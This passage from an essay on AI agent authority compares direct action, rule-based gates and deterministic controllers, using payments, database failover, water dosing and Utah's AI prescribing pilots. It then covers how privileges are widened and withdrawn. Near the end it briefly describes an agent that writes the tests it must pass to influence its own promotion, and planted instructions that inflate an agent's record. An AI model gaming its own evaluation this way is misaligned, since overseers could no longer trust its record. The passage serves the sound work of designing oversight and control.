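\text{gate:}\quad & 0.001 \times 0.05\,L + 0.999 \times 0.02 \times 20 = 0.00005L + 0.3996 \\
\text{controller:}\quad & 0.00001L + 0.3 \times 10 = 0.00001L + 3.
\end{aligned}$$

Direct action and the gate cost the same when $0.00095L = 0.3996$, a loss of about $420. The gate and the controller cost the same when $0.00004L = 2.6004$, a loss of about $65,000. Direct action is therefore cheapest below $420, the gate between the two figures, and the controller above $65,000. For a loss of $5,000, direct action costs $5.00 per case, the gate $0.65 and the controller $3.05.

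Verification adds a fixed cost that the owner can spread over all the actions. Suppose verifying the gate costs $20,000 a year and verifying the controller costs $30,000. The table also includes an owner who spends $40,000 a year retesting the direct agent after each model update.

| Situation | Gate becomes cheaper than direct action | Controller becomes cheaper than gate |
|---|---|---|
| No verification costs | $420 | $65,000 |
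| 100,000 actions a year, direct agent untested | $630 | $67,500 |
| 1,000 actions a year, direct agent untested | $21,500 | $315,000 |
| 100,000 actions a year, direct agent retested | $210 | $67,500 |

For a rare action, a custom gate can cost more than the harm it prevents, and having a person approve each action may be better value. But if the owner would otherwise test the agent thoroughly, using a gate saves the cost of that testing. At 1,000 actions a year, the gate would then be cheaper than the tested agent, regardless of the size of the loss.

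Correlated errors mostly affect the choice between the gate and the controller. Suppose a fifth of violations have a cause that also makes the gate miss them, such as a wrong label that both the agent and the gate read. If the gate misses 5% of the rest, it misses 24% in total. The first threshold rises only from $420 to about $530, because the gate still catches most violations. The second falls from $65,000 to about $11,300, because nearly five times as many violations get through. An owner who is unsure whether the gate's errors are independent of the agent's should therefore move to a controller at a much lower threshold.

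The owner can also combine the arrangements by sending the 70% of cases the rules cover to the controller and the other 30% to the agent behind its gate. This costs about $0.000025L + 0.12$ per case, which is cheaper than the gate alone at any loss and cheaper than the controller alone for losses up to about $192,000. The cases the rules cannot cover are probably harder than average, so the real advantage would be smaller. The combination still seems a better starting point than using one arrangement for everything.

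An average can also hide how errors cluster. A controller with one wrong rule may be correct for years and then err in every case that matches the rule, as Knight's server did. If such a run of errors could bankrupt the company, the owner needs a limit on total losses as well as a low expected cost.

### A payment

Suppose an agent handles invoices from a company's suppliers. Bank transfers are hard to reverse, so letting the agent send them directly is a poor choice except for small sums. Code can check most of the policy: the supplier is on the approved list, the account number matches the supplier's record, the invoice matches an open order, and the day's total stays under a cap. Most invoices can wait a day, so refusing is a fairly safe default and a person has time to review exceptions, such as a supplier's new bank account. This case therefore favours a gate that applies fixed rules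 and holds the bank credential.

The cap also limits $L$. The agent's violation rate is harder to limit, because anyone, including an attacker, can send the company an invoice.

The gate must also prevent the same payment from being made twice. Suppose it approves $400 for an invoice and issues a single-use authorization. The bank makes the payment, but its reply is lost. After a timeout, the agent requests approval again and receives a new authorization. A $1,000 cap would not stop the second payment. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (2026) describes this problem and a system that ties each approval to the payment itself rather than to a token. A lasting record prevents a second approval for the same payment. Each payment also keeps one idempotency key, a label that lets the receiving service recognize a repeated request and avoid paying again.

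This protection depends on the bank. According to *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026), software on the sender's side cannot create it for an arbitrary outside service. When a reply goes missing, the sender should look up the recorded result instead of guessing. If the bank offers no lookup, the company should probably treat the money as spent until somebody has called the bank.

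Some payments don't need an agent. If the lease fixes the landlord, the amount and the date, a scheduled script can pay the rent.

### A database failover

A failover has to happen within seconds, and a few sensor readings usually determine whether it is right. Both facts favour giving the privilege to a controller alone. He and Yu reached the same conclusion for small structured tasks.

The controller's rules need some care. *Cognitive Admission Control* (2026) gives an example policy with three conditions for promoting a copy:

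- The copy has zero replication lag, meaning that it has received every change the primary accepted.
- The old primary is fenced, so that it can no longer write.
- The copy is the intended replacement.

If there is no lag reading, the controller requests one. If the reading shows a lag, the controller refuses; otherwise, it still waits for the other conditions. A single reading before fencing is not enough, because the old primary could accept another order in between. Fencing first and then measuring would be safer.

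A strict version of this policy could also block the failover when it is most needed. If the primary has crashed, its last position may be unreadable, which leaves the lag unknown. The owner has to decide in advance how many seconds of lost orders are acceptable to get the database running again, rather than leave that choice to an agent or a controller during the outage.

Fencing also makes a mistaken failover much less harmful. *BtrLog* (2026) describes a logging service in which a new writer obtains a token and installs it on a quorum, a large enough group of the log servers. Those servers then reject the old writer, even if it has not detected that it was replaced. An unnecessary failover therefore causes an interruption instead of two conflicting sets of records.

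When the cause of an outage is unclear, the gate that He and Yu describe can always defer. Deferring protects the data and is a good default for a minute, but customers still can't place orders, so it is a bad default if the outage lasts a day.

Language models in this role may also reverse a correct decision. *Benchmarking LLM-Guided Control-Plane Policies for Backend Fault Isolation in HAProxy* (2026) had models watch a group of web servers and stop traffic to faulty ones. The model identified the fault correctly at some point in 149 runs, but in 83 of those it had reversed the decision by the end. The tests included some very small models and a different task, so the rate may not carry over. A conventional controller can avoid the problem by keeping a server out of use until it has passed health checks for several minutes.

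An agent could still request checks and propose a planned failover before maintenance, and neither requires permission to promote a copy.

### A chemical dosing setpoint in a water plant

Suppose an agent helps a water plant choose its chlorine dose. Too little leaves germs in the water, and too much can harm people who drink it. Operators can hold back badly dosed water while it is still in the plant, but not after it reaches homes.

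The agent should set a target chlorine concentration rather than a pump rate. A dose of 2 mg per litre at a flow of 500 m³ per hour requires 1 kg of chlorine per hour. If the flow falls to 100 m³ per hour and the pump rate stays the same, the dose rises to 10 mg per litre. A deterministic controller can adjust the pump to the flow every second, which an agent cannot do reliably. The agent would only choose a target within a permitted range, perhaps after reading an operator's note about algae in the reservoir.

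A gate can test each target before the controller uses it. *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (2026) describes such a gate for a simulated distillation column, which separates liquids by boiling. For each proposed target, the gate copies the simulated plant's state, runs the copy forward 30 minutes and checks nine safety constraints. If the run violates a constraint or fails, the gate keeps the last target it accepted. The gate contains no learned model, so engineers can reproduce every decision.

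A water plant would need a different simulation period. Suppose the water passes through a well-mixed tank that holds two hours' flow, and the agent's target would eventually raise the chlorine level by 2 mg per litre. After 30 minutes, the level has risen by only

$$2\,(1 - e^{-0.5/2}) \approx 0.44 \text{ mg per litre},$$

so a check at that point could pass a target that later breaks the limit. The simulation should run until the slowest important effect has appeared.

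The distillation gate also assumes that outside conditions stay as they were when the simulation began. During a storm, the incoming water may get dirtier within the half hour and use up more chlorine, so the last accepted target can also become unsafe. Switching off the pump is no better as a general default, because it prevents an overdose but leaves the water untreated. The plant needs a fallback dose that engineers have chosen for each type of incoming water, and a person who can stop the supply.

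A separate interlock, with its own chlorine sensor, should cut off the pump at a fixed upper limit and raise an alarm at a lower one. CISA and its partners would keep this kind of safety decision away from language models. The agent should not be able to change the interlock's limits, the permitted range or the sensor's calibration.

### Utah's acne prescriptions

On 5 October 2026, the startup Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in Utah in which an AI issues first prescriptions for acne. Adults fill in a questionnaire and scan their faces with a phone. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), the AI can choose only from preapproved treatment pathways. It can't prescribe oral drugs or treat severe acne. The system works from images and structured data, so it may not be a language model agent, but it raises the same questions about authority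 as one would.

ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) quotes the company's description of three stages.

| Stage | Patients | What makes a prescription take effect | Physician review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Approval by two physicians | Every case, beforehand |
| 2 | Up to 500 | The AI's decision | Every case afterwards, at least weekly |
| 3 | Later patients | The AI's decision | A 10% sample each month, plus every escalation or side effect |

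ASCO AI in Oncology instead describes one physician in the first stage, daily reviews in the second and weekly samples in the third. ABC News quotes the company directly, so its version is probably closer to the plan.

In the first stage, people decide whether an action goes ahead. From the second stage, the AI holds the privilege, but only for a short list of choices. Letting it act directly seems reasonable here because patients can stop using a cream, the list excludes the most dangerous choices, and the system can refer doubtful cases to a clinician. Code can check a patient's age and allergies but not whether the photograph shows acne or some other condition, so that depends on the AI's judgement.

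Moving to the next stage requires 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. These conditions are useful, but the first stage can't provide strong evidence. If physicians agree with 95 of 100 prescriptions, the true rate of agreement could be as low as about 89%. If none of 100 patients has a serious adverse event, the true rate of such events could still be up to 3%, by the rule of three. Two physicians also checked those patients' prescriptions, so the absence of serious adverse events would reflect the physicians' checks as well as the AI's prescribing. The company's medical adviser told KSL, in *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, that the company had tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand. That would be stronger evidence if those cases resembled the pilot's patients.

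Agreement is also an imperfect measure of safety. Two physicians may reasonably prefer different creams, and a physician who reads the AI's recommendation first may accept a mistake. It would help if physicians wrote down their own choice before seeing the AI's.

The third stage will detect frequent errors but may miss rare ones. If the AI issues 1,000 prescriptions in a month and five are wrong, a random 10% sample has about a 41% chance of including at least one of the five. Reviewing every reported side effect should help, as long as patients report them.

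The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), the contract for the pilot, sets limits that good results alone do not change. Nolla may provide only the services in its proposal, and any change needs written approval signed by all parties. The agreement lasts twelve months and bars Nolla from disclaiming its legal liability for harm. The law professor Sara Gerke told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state contract doesn't settle whether federal law allows the system.

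Utah set stricter thresholds where mistakes could do more harm. Another company, Legion, uses AI to renew psychiatric medication. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, a physician must review the first 250 requests before they go to the pharmacy and the next 1,000 afterwards. The AI's decisions must match the physician's in more than 98% of the first group and more than 99% of the second. Patients go to a clinician immediately if they show signs of suicidality, mania or pregnancy, or if there is a request for human review. Fixed rules like these can apply at every stage, however well the AI performs.

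### Widening a privilege on operating experience

A good record can justify giving an agent more authority, but the amount of evidence required should grow with the possible harm. Suppose a company tolerates an expected loss of $0.50 per payment. If payments are capped at $500, it can accept one wrong payment in 1,000. By the rule of three, showing that the agent meets this rate takes about 3,000 payments without an error. Raising the cap to $5,000 lowers the acceptable rate to one in 10,000 and requires about 30,000 error-free payments. The company also needs evidence from larger payments, because they attract more determined fraud.

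These figures assume that the payments are independent trials. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) examines what happens when an assessor doubts this. At first, each clean run increases the assessor's confidence that failures are rare. After enough clean runs, that confidence can start to fall, because a very long clean record may mean that the runs are so alike that one success nearly guarantees the next. An agent that has paid the same 40 suppliers every month has fewer independent successes than successful payments in its log.

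*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) found an exception for systems simple enough that they may contain no faults, such as some reactor protection systems. Failure-free runs can't reduce confidence in those systems. A gate that checks ten facts might be that simple, but nobody would seriously expect a language model agent to be free of faults. Operating experience is therefore better evidence for the gate than for the agent.

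Incomplete records weaken the case further. If a log shows two failures but not how serious they were, *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) recommends assuming whichever possibility gives the least confidence. A company that wants to widen an agent's privileges later should start recording each action's outcome now, not just whether the call succeeded.

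Zhang and Zhang propose a rule for how far experience can widen a privilege. When the user grants authority, the user also fixes a ceiling $B$, the set of effects that the agent may ever have under that grant. If the system later proposes a set of permissions $P_t^{\text{prop}}$, the active permissions are

$$P_t = P_t^{\text{prop}} \cap B.$$

Permissions can always be reduced, but adding them requires evidence. Evidence cannot raise them past the ceiling without a new grant from the user. For example, the company could set a ceiling of $2,000 per payment, start the agent at $200 and raise the limit in steps. A planted instruction that made the agent's record look better could then raise its limit to $2,000 at most.

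An agent that writes the tests it has to pass can influence its own promotion. Zhang and Zhang show that the security guarantee is then only as strong as the ceiling. For a stronger guarantee, the owner needs evidence that the agent can't produce, such as an independent evaluation or a person's fresh approval. The proof also requires every consequential action to go through a monitor that the agent can't change.

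### Withdrawing a privilege

An owner should withdraw a privilege when the evidence behind it no longer applies, even if nothing has gone wrong. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes authority as reversible and dependent on current evidence, rather than as a reward for maturity. A new model, tool or kind of input can make an old record irrelevant. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (2020) calls changes in operating conditions a major challenge for any argument based on past use.

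Zhang and Zhang propose that the user list in advance the changes that leave a grant in force. Any other change suspends the grant before the next protected action, even if that action is within the ceiling. The change may be in the task rather than the agent. For example, when a coding agent finishes testing and starts to publish its code, its model and tools are the same as before, but its mistakes now reach customers.

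An agent can also lose a privilege because of its measured performance. *Soei* (2026) proposes five levels of autonomy for coding agents, from suggesting changes to deploying them unattended. Each level is granted for one class of task, and an agent loses it automatically if an error measure exceeds its threshold in repeated tests or production data, for instance after a model upgrade.

The number of blocked proposals may be a poor warning signal. With the invented figures above, 10,000 proposals produce about 209 blocks, of which 9 or 10 are real violations. If the agent becomes three times as likely to violate policy, the number of blocks rises to about 228, an increase within ordinary random variation. Somebody has to review at least a sample of the blocks to notice the change.

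After a serious failure, the count of clean cases should start again. In nuclear practice, according to *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, engineers take a protection system offline, repair it and resume testing with a new sequence of demands. An agent's owner who rewrites its instructions after a wrong payment should also restart the count, because a different configuration produced the earlier record.

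Withdrawing a privilege should also take fewer people than granting it. *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem* (2026) analyses a design in which a group of agents can gain autonomy only in a joint step, while a supervisor can remove it alone. But the supervisor's own voting rule could reject the removal, so guaranteeing removal requires either a proof that the rule will never do so or a separate way to revoke permissions. For the latter, a company could use a switch that cancels the agent's credentials directly at the bank or hosting service.

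A plan for a pilot should also specify beforehand who can use the switch to stop it and on what grounds. In an April 2026 letter, Utah's medical licensing board strongly recommended suspending an earlier pilot in which an AI from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions (Hooper Lundy, *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program*). Eleven of the board's 14 members had signed the letter, as the state noted in its reply the next day (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026). The board could recommend a suspension, but a different office had granted the agreement.

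An owner also has to consider when the withdrawal takes effect. Cancelling a payment agent's credential between two payments is harmless, but cancelling an agent's access halfway through a database conversion may do damage. In that case, unless the agent is doing harm at that moment, the system should let it reach the next recoverable state or hand over to a script that can finish the job.
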